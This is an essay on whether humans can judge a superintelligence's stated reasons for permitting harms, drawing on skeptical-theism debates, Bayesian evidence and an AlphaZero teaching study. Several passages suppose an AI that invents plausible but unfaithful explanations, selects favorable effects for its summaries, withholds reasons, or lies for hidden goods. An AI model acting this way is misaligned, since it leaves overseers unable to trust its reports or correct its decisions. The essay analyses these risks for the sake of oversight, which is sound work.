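# Whether a superintelligence's explanations can give humans access to its reasons

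## What it takes to have access to another mind's reasons

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. If people relied on one to run hospitals, power grids or roads, it would sometimes permit a harm that it could have prevented. Humans do this too, often rightly, as when a parent lets a child fail a test the child did not study for. People can usually work out why another person permitted a harm. But with a superintelligence, they might look hard, find no good reason, and be unable to tell whether there was none or whether it was beyond their understanding.

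Philosophers of religion have debated a similar problem for decades. They ask why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow so much suffering that seems to serve no purpose. Skeptical theists answer that humans should not expect to see God's reasons, so failing to see any is poor evidence that God has none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Timothy Perrine points out that atheists and agnostics can accept this too, since it concerns the limits of human judgment and does not assume that God exists.

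People could ask a superintelligence for its reasons, whereas God is usually silent about why he permits suffering. Whether the superintelligence's answer would help them judge depends on what makes something good evidence, and the debate about God has produced some unusually exact tools for working that out.

### The fawn and the needle

In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe argued from a single example. Lightning starts a forest fire, the fire burns a fawn, and the fawn lies in agony for five days before it dies. Fawns have no free will to misuse, so that can't explain the suffering, and an all-powerful being could easily have prevented it. Rowe could think of no greater good that required the suffering and no equal or worse evil that it prevented. He concluded that some suffering is probably pointless and that, since God would permit no pointless suffering, God probably does not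 exist.

In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) recalled that he had naively expected theists to grant his step about pointless suffering and reply that they had stronger reasons for theism. Stephen Wykstra, who had attended a summer seminar that Rowe taught in 1982, rejected the step in a reply published in 1984. He objected to the move from "we see no good reason for this" to "there is probably no good reason for it". He later named it the noseeum inference, after a biting insect that is normally too small to see.

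Some inferences of this form are good. Someone who looks into a garage from the door and sees neither a dog nor fleas may conclude that there is no dog, but not that there are no fleas, because fleas would be invisible from there. Wykstra and Perrine make the same point in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* with a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, inspects it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to inject the patient. The patient should object, because the needle would look the same with viruses on it.

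Wykstra turned this into a general rule, which he named CORNEA, for Condition of ReasoNable Epistemic Access. You may treat an observation as strong evidence for a claim only if you can reasonably believe that, had the claim been false, the observation would likely have been different in a way you could notice. This is the discernible-difference test. The dog example passes it, but the flea and virus examples do not.

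Rowe claimed that no good reason exists for the fawn's suffering. Wykstra thought that even if God did have a good reason, the scene in the forest would look the same to us. He compared the gap between God's wisdom and ours to the gap between an adult and a one-month-old infant, who does not understand why adults do things. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster is in a milder version of the same position. The beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win but cannot see what many of the moves are for.

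Rowe disputed only how Wykstra applied the rule. He argued that God's knowing of goods beyond human understanding does not make it likely that he permits suffering for the sake of those goods. If the goods that justify suffering benefit the sufferers, people would have some reason to expect to recognize them once they arrived. Only extra religious doctrines, such as a reward at the end of the world, imply that these goods are hidden, and those doctrines do not follow from the idea of a perfect being alone. Rowe's reasoning seems valid, but it shows only that Wykstra needs a further argument, not that he lacks one. Likewise, a superintelligence would know a great deal that no human knows, but its reason for permitting a particular thing might still be a plain fact about traffic.

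### How strong is strong?

If a card player glimpses that the next card is red, the probability that it is the jack of hearts doubles from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but it would still be foolish to bet on the jack. Evidence can make a claim more probable and still leave it very improbable, so a rule about "strong" evidence has to define "strong".

Wykstra and Perrine fix it with the idea of levering evidence, which is new evidence strong enough to move a person from suspended judgment to belief. They put suspended judgment at roughly 0.5 and belief at about 0.99 or more, but stress that the numbers are only there to make the idea definite. They also weigh each piece of evidence on its own, and treat the effect of opposing evidence as a separate matter.

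CORNEA, which limits what a person may claim about the evidence, rests on a second principle, CORE, which concerns how good the evidence actually is. Under CORE, something is levering evidence for a claim only if it would in fact likely have been different had the claim been false. Evidence can meet this condition even when a person has no grounds to rely on it. Suppose a market stall notorious for selling broken thermometers sells an accurate one. Its readings follow the temperature, so they meet CORE's condition, but a buyer who knows only the stall's reputation has no good reason to trust them. The same could be true of a superintelligence's explanations. It might be scrupulously honest and always right, which would make its explanations excellent evidence, but people would not yet have grounds to rely on them.

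Both principles contain the phrase "would likely have been different". Wykstra and Perrine read it as a statement about probability: the chance of getting this evidence, if the claim is false, is below one half. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence, P(E | not-H) < 0.5. This connects the rule to Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for how a probability should change when evidence comes in:

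P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

The left side is how probable the claim is after the evidence. P(H) is how probable it was before, and the other terms are the chances of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

Perrine uses the theorem in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism* to prove that levering evidence has to meet the condition. If evidence raises a claim's probability from 0.5 or lower to 0.99 or higher, the second product in the theorem's denominator can be at most one ninety-ninth of the first. The first cannot exceed 0.5, so the second is at most about 0.005. (Perrine prints 0.052 here, a slip that does not affect his conclusion.) Since the claim's initial probability of being false was at least 0.5, P(E | not-H) can be at most about 0.01.

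That is much stricter than one half. Evidence that would turn up 49% of the time even if the claim were false passes the official test, yet it can raise a person's confidence in the claim from 0.5 to at most about 0.67. The one-half threshold is therefore useful for ruling out hopeless evidence, such as the doctor's clean-looking needle, but is a poor guide to when someone has enough evidence.

Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs showed that adding an irrelevant fact to the evidence can bring its probability below the threshold. Suppose the doctor also rolls a die, which comes up 3, and offers as evidence the combined fact that the needle looks clean and the die shows a 3. If there are viruses on the needle, the probability of that combination is at most one in six, which is below one half, even though the roll has no bearing on whether there are viruses. Perrine replies that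 CORNEA is meant to be a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. The combination is exactly as probable with viruses as without them, so it fails a more basic requirement on evidence.

His reply seems right for most purposes, and it is useful when the evidence is a piece of writing. An explanation's weight as evidence depends on how often one that good would appear if the claim were true, compared with how often one that good would appear if the claim were false. The improbability of its exact wording doesn't matter, because any particular page of explanation is extremely improbable either way.

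### McBrayer's lottery

Justin McBrayer, in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009), argued that CORNEA is false because it would rule out far too much evidence. Many beliefs rest on inductive evidence, such as past patterns and known odds, which would often be the same if the belief were false. A man with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery believes that he will lose, but the odds he knows would be no different if he were about to win. A father believes that his son is asleep at three o'clock because the boy nearly always naps from two to four. If the boy were awake today, the father's memory of those earlier naps would be the same. CORNEA therefore seems to imply, absurdly, that neither man has strong evidence for his belief.

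Wykstra and Perrine answer that McBrayer has misread the conditional. He considers the nearest possible world where the belief is false, which differs from ours only by one stroke of luck. The conditional, as they intend it, concerns a probability across all the ways the belief could be false, weighted by how likely each was before the evidence came in.

To show the difference, they first have to change McBrayer's lottery example, because in his version the evidence barely affects the ticket holder's confidence that he will lose. The ticket holder starts out not knowing the size of the lottery. If every size from one ticket to a million is equally likely, his chance of winning is only about 1 in 70,000, so he is nearly certain to lose before he learns anything. In their version, Holt buys the only ticket in a church raffle and one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. His brother steals one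 of the two, and Holt does not know which. Holt's credence that his remaining ticket is a loser is now about 0.5. Then his brother, who is compulsively honest, confesses that he took the raffle ticket, and Holt rightly concludes that he is holding a loser.

The test is whether the confession would likely have been different if Holt were holding a winner. In the nearest world where he wins, he has an extremely lucky lottery ticket and the confession is the same, which is McBrayer's result. But if Holt holds a winner, it is almost certainly because he still has the raffle ticket, and in that case his brother would have confessed to stealing the other ticket. Given that Holt holds a winner, the chance of the actual confession is about one in a million, so the evidence easily passes the test.

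Merlussi and Miranda, in *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?*, point out that this reply works only if the probability reading does not imply McBrayer's nearest-world reading. Perrine had offered an example to show that it does not. An urn holds a crimson, a scarlet, a cream and a blue ball, and someone draws the crimson one. Given that the ball is not crimson, the chance that it is red is one in three. Yet it seems false that the ball would not have been red if the person had not drawn the crimson one, since they might have drawn the scarlet one. Merlussi and Miranda reply that this verdict depends on David Lewis's theory of conditionals like this. On Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, the statement is neither true nor false, so the example no longer proves what Perrine needs.

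The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as still open. But the dispute probably matters less than it seems for anyone weighing an explanation, because Perrine's limit on P(E | not-H) follows from Bayes' theorem. The limit applies to anyone who revises beliefs by that theorem, under either theory of conditionals.

### Silence

Rowe also argued from God's silence. He thought theists hurt their case when they compared God, as they often do, to a loving parent whose small child cannot understand a painful treatment. Loving parents explain what they can to a child in the hospital, and when they cannot explain, they sit by the bed and make sure the child knows they are there. By that standard, Rowe wrote, God has been "on holiday for centuries". Many people have suffered horribly with no sense of any such presence, and he pointed to the literature on the victims of the Holocaust.

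This supplies what the noseeum inference lacked. Wykstra had said that the world would look the same to us whether or not God had good reasons. Rowe could now reply that it would look different, because if God had good reasons, he would tell us what they are, or at least comfort us while we waited.

Michael Bergmann replies that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are, so we have no good reason to think that God's silence serves no good purpose. Rowe conceded that his appeal to love does not refute this, since it remains possible that some outweighing good would be lost if God made himself known to people who are suffering. He still thought the silence makes God's existence less likely.

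Bergmann's reply is hard to answer, partly because it would excuse a silence of any length. A superintelligence could also use it, declining to explain why it permitted a harm and saying that it had good reasons for declining. The people asking would then be in Rowe's position, with only the harm itself to guess from. If the superintelligence did explain, they would have a kind of evidence that Rowe never had.

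### The mountain road

Testimony can be very strong evidence. Wykstra and Perrine mention a colleague who says that he has three children. The listener, who had no opinion beforehand, now reasonably believes him without having seen any of the children. The remark is strong evidence because a man who did not have three children would hardly ever say that he did. Testimony can give people access to facts they could not have discovered on their own, provided that the speaker would probably have said something else if the facts had been different.

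Suppose that a superintelligence manages the roads in a mountain region. Ten people die each year on a road over a pass, which the superintelligence could close but leaves open. The region's safety engineers look for a good reason and find none. They know that the system's forecasts draw on far more than they can survey, so they would probably have found nothing even if there were a good reason, and the noseeum inference fails for them as it failed for Rowe. They suspend judgment, giving a probability of 0.5 that there is a good reason, and ask the superintelligence why it leaves the road open. It replies that closing the pass would send traffic onto a longer road beside a lake and delay ambulances by forty minutes, and that about fourteen people a year would die as a result. The engineers find this convincing.

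Rowe wanted strong evidence that there was no good reason, and the discernible-difference test was used to defend God against his argument. The engineers want strong evidence that there is a good reason, so the same test now makes the superintelligence harder to defend. Its explanation for leaving the road open is strong evidence only if the explanation would likely have been less convincing if the superintelligence had no good reason.

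Suppose the superintelligence produces a convincing explanation 95% of the time when its reason is good and 90% of the time when its reason is bad. If half of 200 permissions have good reasons, the good ones yield 95 convincing explanations and the bad ones yield 90. Of these 185 convincing explanations, 95 have a good reason behind them, or about 51%. An explanation that the engineers cannot fault should therefore raise their probability that the reason is good from 0.5 to only 0.51.

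The table keeps the 95% fixed and changes only how often a bad reason yields a convincing explanation.

| Chance that a bad reason yields a convincing explanation | Belief that the reason is good, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.96% | 0.99 |

For belief to reach 0.99, a bad reason must yield a convincing explanation less than 1% of the time. Belief depends almost entirely on how often the superintelligence would fail to make a bad reason look good. Even if it could explain its good reasons convincingly every time, and nothing else changed, belief would rise only to about 0.53.

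The engineers would learn more from an unconvincing explanation than from a convincing one. On the same figures, 5 of the good permissions and 10 of the bad ones come with an unconvincing explanation, so after hearing one, their belief that the permission is good should drop to one in three. Asking repeatedly would not help much. Raising that belief from 0.5 to 0.99 would take 85 convincing explanations, and only if each were independent of the others given the truth. They would not be independent, because whatever skill let the system make a bad reason convincing the first time would still be there for the other 84.

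These percentages are invented, and the real ones might be much more favorable. But the 90% is plausible for a mind that explains things much better than any human does. By contrast, the colleague with three children has no special skill at making people think he has children, and anyone could check by visiting his house.

### Which reason, and what kind of explanation

"Good reason" has so far meant two different things. A justifying reason is a consideration that would make the act right, whether or not the agent acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration that led the agent to act. Philosophers of religion also make this distinction. When Wykstra and Perrine speak of a good that would justify God in allowing an evil, they mean one that would be enough to justify it, whether or not it is God's actual reason. A theodicy is an attempt to give God's real reasons, while a defense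 is an attempt to give only reasons he could have had.

In the mountain road case, what justifies the permission could easily differ from what motivated it. Perhaps closing the pass really would cause fourteen deaths a year, but the superintelligence left it open because trucks use it to bring parts to a data center. The permission is then justified, but the people of the region are lucky that it is. The motive hardly matters if they only want to know whether the road should stay open this year, since they could in principle check the forecast about the lake road without knowing the motive. It matters a great deal if they want to know whether to trust the next permission.

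A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, while a plausible explanation is one that a human finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The engineers could tell only that the explanation they received was plausible. It might be unfaithful and still point to a real justification, as in the case of the trucks. A faithful explanation might seem bizarre to them and fail to convince them.

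The distinction helps explain where the 90% could come from. In some of the bad cases, the superintelligence knows it has no good reason and makes one up. Theologians have a similar worry about God, which they call divine deception. In other cases, the superintelligence has made an honest but convincing mistake. Explanations that were always faithful would rule out made-up reasons, though only experiments can show how close any AI system comes to that. They would not rule out honest mistakes. The superintelligence could sincerely forecast fourteen deaths on the lake road, leave the pass open for that reason, report its reasoning accurately, and still be wrong about the deaths.

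## The case that its reasons will not fit into a human explanation

In the mountain road case, the superintelligence could state its reason in two sentences, but many of its reasons might be much longer. Suppose that closing the pass would still cause about fourteen deaths a year, but through 30,000 small effects instead of one large one. A blood delivery arrives late, a tired driver takes the lake road, and a nurse quits her clinic because the new commute is too long. Each effect slightly raises or lowers somebody's risk of dying, and only the sum matters. The superintelligence could give the engineers the sum, which is just its conclusion, or all 30,000 effects, which nobody could hold in mind at once.

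### Yampolskiy's two claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks advanced AI can't avoid this choice. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defends two claims. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The claims are nearly the same, since the second follows from the first. They differ mainly in whether they attribute the problem to the AI, which can't shorten its reasons without distorting them, or to people, who can't follow those reasons at full length.

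His example is an AI that approves or refuses mortgages after weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be useless to most people. If the AI cites only the top two, it leaves out 98 that also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have gone the other way.

Yampolskiy offers several arguments that some decisions will always be like this. One relies on the theorem that no method of data compression can shorten every file without losing information, because there are 2^N different files of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. But the theorem is about keeping all the information, and Yampolskiy himself requires an explanation to keep only what is relevant to the decision. A record of every car that crossed a mountain pass last year might be almost impossible to shorten, while the reason for leaving the pass open fits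 on one line. His conclusion requires that the relevant part is sometimes both very long and impossible to shorten, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

He adds that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes make worse ones. People might accept that tradeoff. In the mountain region, this restriction would mean closing the pass whenever the superintelligence couldn't explain why it should stay open. If its unexplained reason was a good one, four more people would die each year.

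Another argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. In that case the argument shows very little, because someone could just as well match the first decision with "1 = 1", the second with "2 = 2" and so on, and every decision would have a proof.

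He also points out that simple kinds of computer provably cannot do everything more complex kinds can, and that a human mind has finitely many states while some possible minds have far more. He grants that with unlimited time people might belong to the same computational class as the machines, so the first point is about limits on time and memory. The second shows that people could not represent everything about such a mind, but understanding does not always require a complete representation, since people can understand why a kettle boils without representing every molecule in it.

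Yampolskiy makes a plausible claim about human limits, but he does not prove that a superintelligence's reasons for permitting harms would be beyond human understanding. People can keep about seven items in short-term memory, while a neural network may have billions of weights. Reading a billion weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 32 years. He also compares superintelligence and humans to adults and small children. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults talk about a seed and an egg because the child would not understand the full account. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any idea that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. The number is a guess, but it would be surprising if human understanding had no limit.

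Some chess moves are right for reasons that have no known short explanation. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. A grandmaster can replay the moves but can't say what most of them are for. As far as anyone knows, the hundredth move is right only because every alternative takes longer or fails to win. A superintelligence might permit a harm for a reason that is just as hard to explain briefly.

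### An interpreter as opaque as the world

*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025), an article in *Religious Studies*, reaches a similar conclusion about the problem of evil. It argues that any AI powerful enough to trace the consequences that people can't would probably be as opaque to us as the world is, so people would only replace the ignorance that skeptical theists appeal to with ignorance of how the AI works.

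An answer can be clear even when the workings behind it are opaque, so the reply's step from opaque workings to an opaque answer doesn't always hold. Nobody can follow the operations inside a chess program, but anyone who knows the rules can verify a checkmate in two moves that it finds. The workings matter when people can't check the answer separately, because then they have to trust whatever produced it. For example, an AI might report that the death of Rowe's fawn kept a disease out of the herd and so prevented a famine two centuries later. Checking that would take the same ability to trace consequences that people lacked in the first place. The argument is therefore strong for the problem of evil as a whole, and weaker for a harm whose consequences people can measure within a year or two.

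The article also holds that knowing the causes would not be enough. For an evil to be defeated, people would need what it calls a relational understanding of why God permitted it. In philosophy, an evil is defeated, and not just outweighed, when it is part of a larger whole that is good partly because of it. Relational understanding is presumably the kind that one person has of another. A woman whose brother missed her wedding may know all about the canceled train and still not understand why he never called. More facts about trains wouldn't help, because she wants to understand her brother and where she stands with him. The article doubts that even our post-human descendants could understand God in this way.

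The engineers can probably do without relational understanding if they only want to know whether the road should stay open, but the families of the ten people who die on it each year might badly want it.

### Infants and older children

Wykstra compared humans to a one-month-old infant. He thought the infant might discern some of his mother's purposes but was unlikely to discern most of his parents' purposes in allowing the pains he suffers.

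A parent can't explain a vaccination to a one-month-old, however good the parent is at explaining things, because the infant has no language and no idea of disease. If humans are to a superintelligence as infants are to their parents, then asking it for its reasons is pointless.

The philosopher Trent Dougherty argued that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The more benevolent a being is, the more it will want those who suffer to understand why. Greater wisdom would help it find a way to explain, and greater power would help it succeed. Part of this applies to a superintelligence. Its skill at explaining should grow with its other abilities, though its wish to be understood might not.

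The comparison depends largely on the child's age. Parents often explain vaccinations to ten-year-olds, and human adults seem closer to the ten-year-old than to the infant. Adults can define new terms, write down arguments too long to remember, and divide a large problem among hundreds of people. Ten engineers could split up the list of 30,000 effects and, at a minute per effect, read all of it in a little over a week. But these methods help more when a reason is long than when it is strange. If a reason depended on concepts that no human could learn, a bigger team wouldn't help, and nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's reasons would be like that.

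### What a failed explanation is worth

If a superintelligence can't convey many of its good reasons, a failed explanation is weaker evidence that it has no good reason than in the earlier case, where its good reasons nearly always came with convincing explanations. Suppose that it can't convey 60% of its good reasons. Before the engineers treat a failed explanation as strong evidence that there is no good reason, CORNEA requires them to ask how likely the failure would have been if there were one. That likelihood is 60%, so they would probably have seen the same failure even if there were a good reason, and their inference fails at the same point as Rowe's.

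Far less than 60% would be enough to block it. Perrine's limit of about 1% applies here too, so a failed explanation could convince the engineers that there was no good reason only if the superintelligence could convey about 99% of its good reasons. Ordinary difficulty in explaining one good reason in twenty would be enough, even without Yampolskiy's impossibility results.

A failed explanation can still be evidence about whether a reason is good, depending on how often good and bad reasons each fail to convince. Suppose an honest superintelligence fails to convince people of 60% of its good reasons and 95% of its bad ones. A failure should then lower the engineers' belief that the reason is good from 0.5 to about 0.39. If both kinds failed equally often, a failure should not change their belief. If the superintelligence could instead make 90% of its bad reasons convincing, a failure should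 raise their belief to about 0.86, because out of 100 good and 100 bad reasons, 60 good ones and only 10 bad ones would come with failed explanations.

If the superintelligence can convey 40% of its good reasons, the chance that it fails to convey ten good reasons in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. *The parent analogy* (2017) uses a similar argument against skeptical theism. Wykstra's comparison predicts that many sufferings will seem pointless, but many people find that most do. A superintelligence could answer, sometimes correctly, that its ten failures all concerned the same difficult subject and so were not independent. But if it gives the same answer after a hundred failures on a dozen subjects, people should start to doubt that it could ever convey 40% of its good reasons, or that its reasons were good.

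### What a simplification has to keep

Scientists rely on simplified accounts all the time, including ones they know to be false. This challenges the case so far, which assumes that people can't have access to a reason that is too long to give in full. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law relates pressure, volume and temperature very well under ordinary conditions. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that idealizations like this can improve an explanation. A model of a gas that ignores collisions between molecules helps people see that the collisions make no difference to the behavior they want to explain, so adding every collision would make the explanation worse even though the model would be more accurate.

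Yampolskiy's standard of 100% accuracy would rule out nearly every explanation humans have given each other. He writes that there is a "huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". This is sometimes true, and the mortgage case shows when. Suppose the AI approves any applicant whose total score is above zero. The top two facts contribute +10 and the other 98 together contribute −4, so the applicant passes with 6. An explanation that cites only the top two is inaccurate, but it points to the right verdict. If the other 98 contributed −12, the applicant would fail, but the top two facts would still suggest approval.

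A compressed explanation, meaning a shorter account of reasoning too long or complex to give in full, can therefore leave out almost everything and still pass the discernible-difference test. It only has to include whatever would have reversed the verdict. If the full reason had been bad, the short version should probably have looked worse in a way people could notice. For the mountain road, the superintelligence might describe the 200 largest effects and add that the remaining 29,800 could change the total by at most one death a year. If that were true, it would be enough, because the margin is four deaths.

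The proviso weakens the comparison with science. Physicists know what they can safely ignore because they have measured real gases, but the engineers would have only the superintelligence's word that the remaining effects are small. The superintelligence would also choose which 200 effects to describe, and it could choose ones that favor its decision. Compression passes the test only if something would have made the summary include unfavorable effects too, such as a selection rule that the superintelligence didn't control.

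In some cases there may be no adequate summary. If the 30,000 effects are all about the same size and nearly cancel out, any short list of them is unrepresentative or inconclusive, and the only accurate short statement is their total.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

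They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from its search. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was at least as strong in the preferred line as in the inferior ones at every step. In symbols, they looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfied

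v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻(t) its activity at the same step of an inferior one. When the idea was something AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Minimizing v favored patterns that involved few parts of the network, to isolate a single idea.

The researchers then filtered the ideas in two stages. They first tried to teach each idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the idea applied. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the ideas that patterns in AlphaZero's games captured better than patterns in human games did, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

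Each grandmaster received three or four of the surviving ideas, with four puzzles for each idea. They attempted the puzzles, then studied them alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
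| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move from the opponent, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

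Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a player who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards. It also reports that after the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

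Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and their results support no stronger claim. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. They compared each player only with their own earlier score, so some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles, or from the players learning to look for strange moves in general. Many of the ideas the filters discarded were probably familiar or applied to only a single position, so the 97.6% figure does not estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the grandmasters saw only ideas that another program had already learned.

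Even so, the study is evidence against the infant comparison, at least in chess. AlphaZero, a superhuman player, used some ideas that were new to the best human players, and they seem to have learned part of this from four examples per idea. But the examples did not quite give them an explanation. The method produced no description in words, and the researchers found the ideas hard to label without oversimplifying them. They could describe one only as, roughly, maneuvers that span the board. The players learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves, which is possible without being able to say why the moves are good.

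Chess is probably an easy case. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the ones AlphaZero had developed for itself, so the grandmasters and the program already shared many concepts. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in the world. And the researchers took the ideas from inside a program that had no stake in persuading anyone, whereas the engineers would be asking a superintelligence to justify itself.

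An answer counted as correct if it matched what AlphaZero would have played, so a grandmaster who absorbed one of the program's mistakes would have earned full marks. The experiment therefore tested whether people could learn the program's judgment, not whether they could tell its good judgments from its bad ones. In chess, a player who doubts a move can easily check it by trying it against strong opponents, then going back to the same position and trying the alternative. The engineers, by contrast, could close the pass for a year and count the deaths, but they could not run the same year again with the pass open.

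## Whether the word of a ruler with hidden reasons can be trusted

The engineers cannot rerun a year to test the superintelligence's explanation, so they would have to take part of it on trust. Since 2010, philosophers of religion have argued about whether anyone could reasonably trust a being whose reasons are hidden. If God lets a fawn burn for the sake of a good that humans can't imagine, he might also lie to them for such a good.

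### Wielenberg's argument

Erik Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, raised this problem for claims that people believe only because God has told them so. One is the Christian claim that all who believe in Christ will have eternal life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If skeptical theism is true, then whatever God tells us, we have no grounds for thinking it unlikely that some good beyond our understanding would justify him in saying it even if it were false.
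2. If we have no such grounds, then we don't know anything that rests on God's word alone, unless we have good reason to think that God would not lie even when a lie was justified.
3. So if skeptical theism is true, we don't know anything that rests on God's word alone, unless we have that reason.
4. We don't have that reason.
5. So if skeptical theism is true, we don't know anything that rests on God's word alone.

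The "unless" clause covers the possibility that God is sometimes justified in lying but rarely or never does it. Wielenberg claimed only that the argument is at least as plausible as the skeptical theists' reply to Rowe, not that it is sound. He concluded that they can't comfortably accept the reply and reject the argument.

The argument does not affect claims that people can confirm in some other way. If God tells someone that Paris is the capital of France, they can confirm it in an atlas, which also shows that God had no overriding reason to lie. Similarly, the engineers could drive an ambulance around the lake and time it, but it would be much harder to check that the delay would kill about fourteen people a year.

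### The trip to Kalamazoo

Aaron Segal replied in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) with the example of a wife who tells her husband that she is going to Kalamazoo. She would lie to him only for a very good reason, so if she is lying, the lie is probably justified. But it may still be very unlikely that she is lying. Wielenberg's first premise likewise concerns the chance that a lie would be justified if God told one. That chance is 100% for a perfectly good God, who would never tell an unjustified lie, but it doesn't determine how often he lies.

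Segal also found a logical gap in the argument. Even if we have no grounds to believe that God lacks a good reason to lie, and none to believe that he would refrain if he had one, we may still have grounds to believe that one or the other is true. Someone who tosses a coin and doesn't look has no grounds to believe it landed heads and none to believe it landed tails, but knows it landed one way or the other. Likewise, a person might know that God has not lied without knowing whether he lacked a reason or declined to act on one. Segal suggested several ways to know this. Perhaps most assertions are true, or most of God's are. Perhaps a morally perfect being is unlikely to do something that is normally wrong. Or perhaps, as the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held, people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to.

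Segal is right that a lie can be improbable even if it would probably be justified. But the husband has evidence about his wife that nobody has about God. He knows roughly what reasons for lying come up in a marriage and how rarely they do. A surprise party might justify inventing a trip to Kalamazoo, but surprise parties are rare. If humans can't tell how often God has good reasons to permit terrible suffering, as skeptical theists hold, it's hard to see how they could tell that his good reasons to lie are rarer.

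### Sally and the urn

Stephen Law's *Sceptical theism and a lying God* (2014) defends Wielenberg by considering only reasons that God would be certain to act on, which removes the "unless" clause. Rowe's argument already assumes that such reasons exist, because it assumes that God would be certain to prevent pointless suffering. God's goodness then offers no protection against lies, because a perfectly good being would be certain to lie if lying were the right thing to do.

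Law's main example is Sally, who draws a ball from an urn before she tells you something. If the ball is black, she lies, and otherwise she tells the truth. You don't know how many of the balls are black. Ordinarily you might believe Sally, but once you know about the urn you shouldn't, even though you have no evidence that she is probably lying. Law generalizes that if someone's word is your only reason to believe something, and you can't tell how likely they are to be lying, you no longer have a good reason to believe it. He argues that skeptical theists are in this position whenever they have only God's word to go on.

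CORNEA leads to the same conclusion, because you have no reason to believe that Sally would probably have said something else if her statement had been false. Wykstra can't easily reject Law's rule, since he used a very similar one against Rowe. Law credits John Beaudoin with the related point that if ignorance about God's reasons for lying doesn't undermine trust in his word, it is unclear why ignorance about his reasons for permitting evil should undermine Rowe's inference.

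### Other defenses of God's word

McBrayer and Swenson (2012) grant that God might be lying but doubt that this matters. Other people have lied to us, and we often can't tell whether they are lying now, yet it is still reasonable to believe much of what they say. But an earlier argument in the same article counts against this comparison. There they argue that evidence about human behavior gives us little reason to draw conclusions about God, who knows of many more goods and many more ways to obtain them. They also hold that, other things being equal, God would tell us only the truth. Law answers with the example of John, who would be naked at home, other things being equal. But John lives with people who are easily offended, so other things are rarely equal and he usually wears clothes.

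In *Skeptical Theism Unscathed*, Perry Hendricks argues that the answer depends on what knowledge is. Externalists think a true belief can be knowledge if properly working faculties produced it in suitable conditions, even if the believer can't tell that this happened. On that view, if God is honest, people who believe what he tells them can know it, even if they can't rule out that he has a reason to lie.

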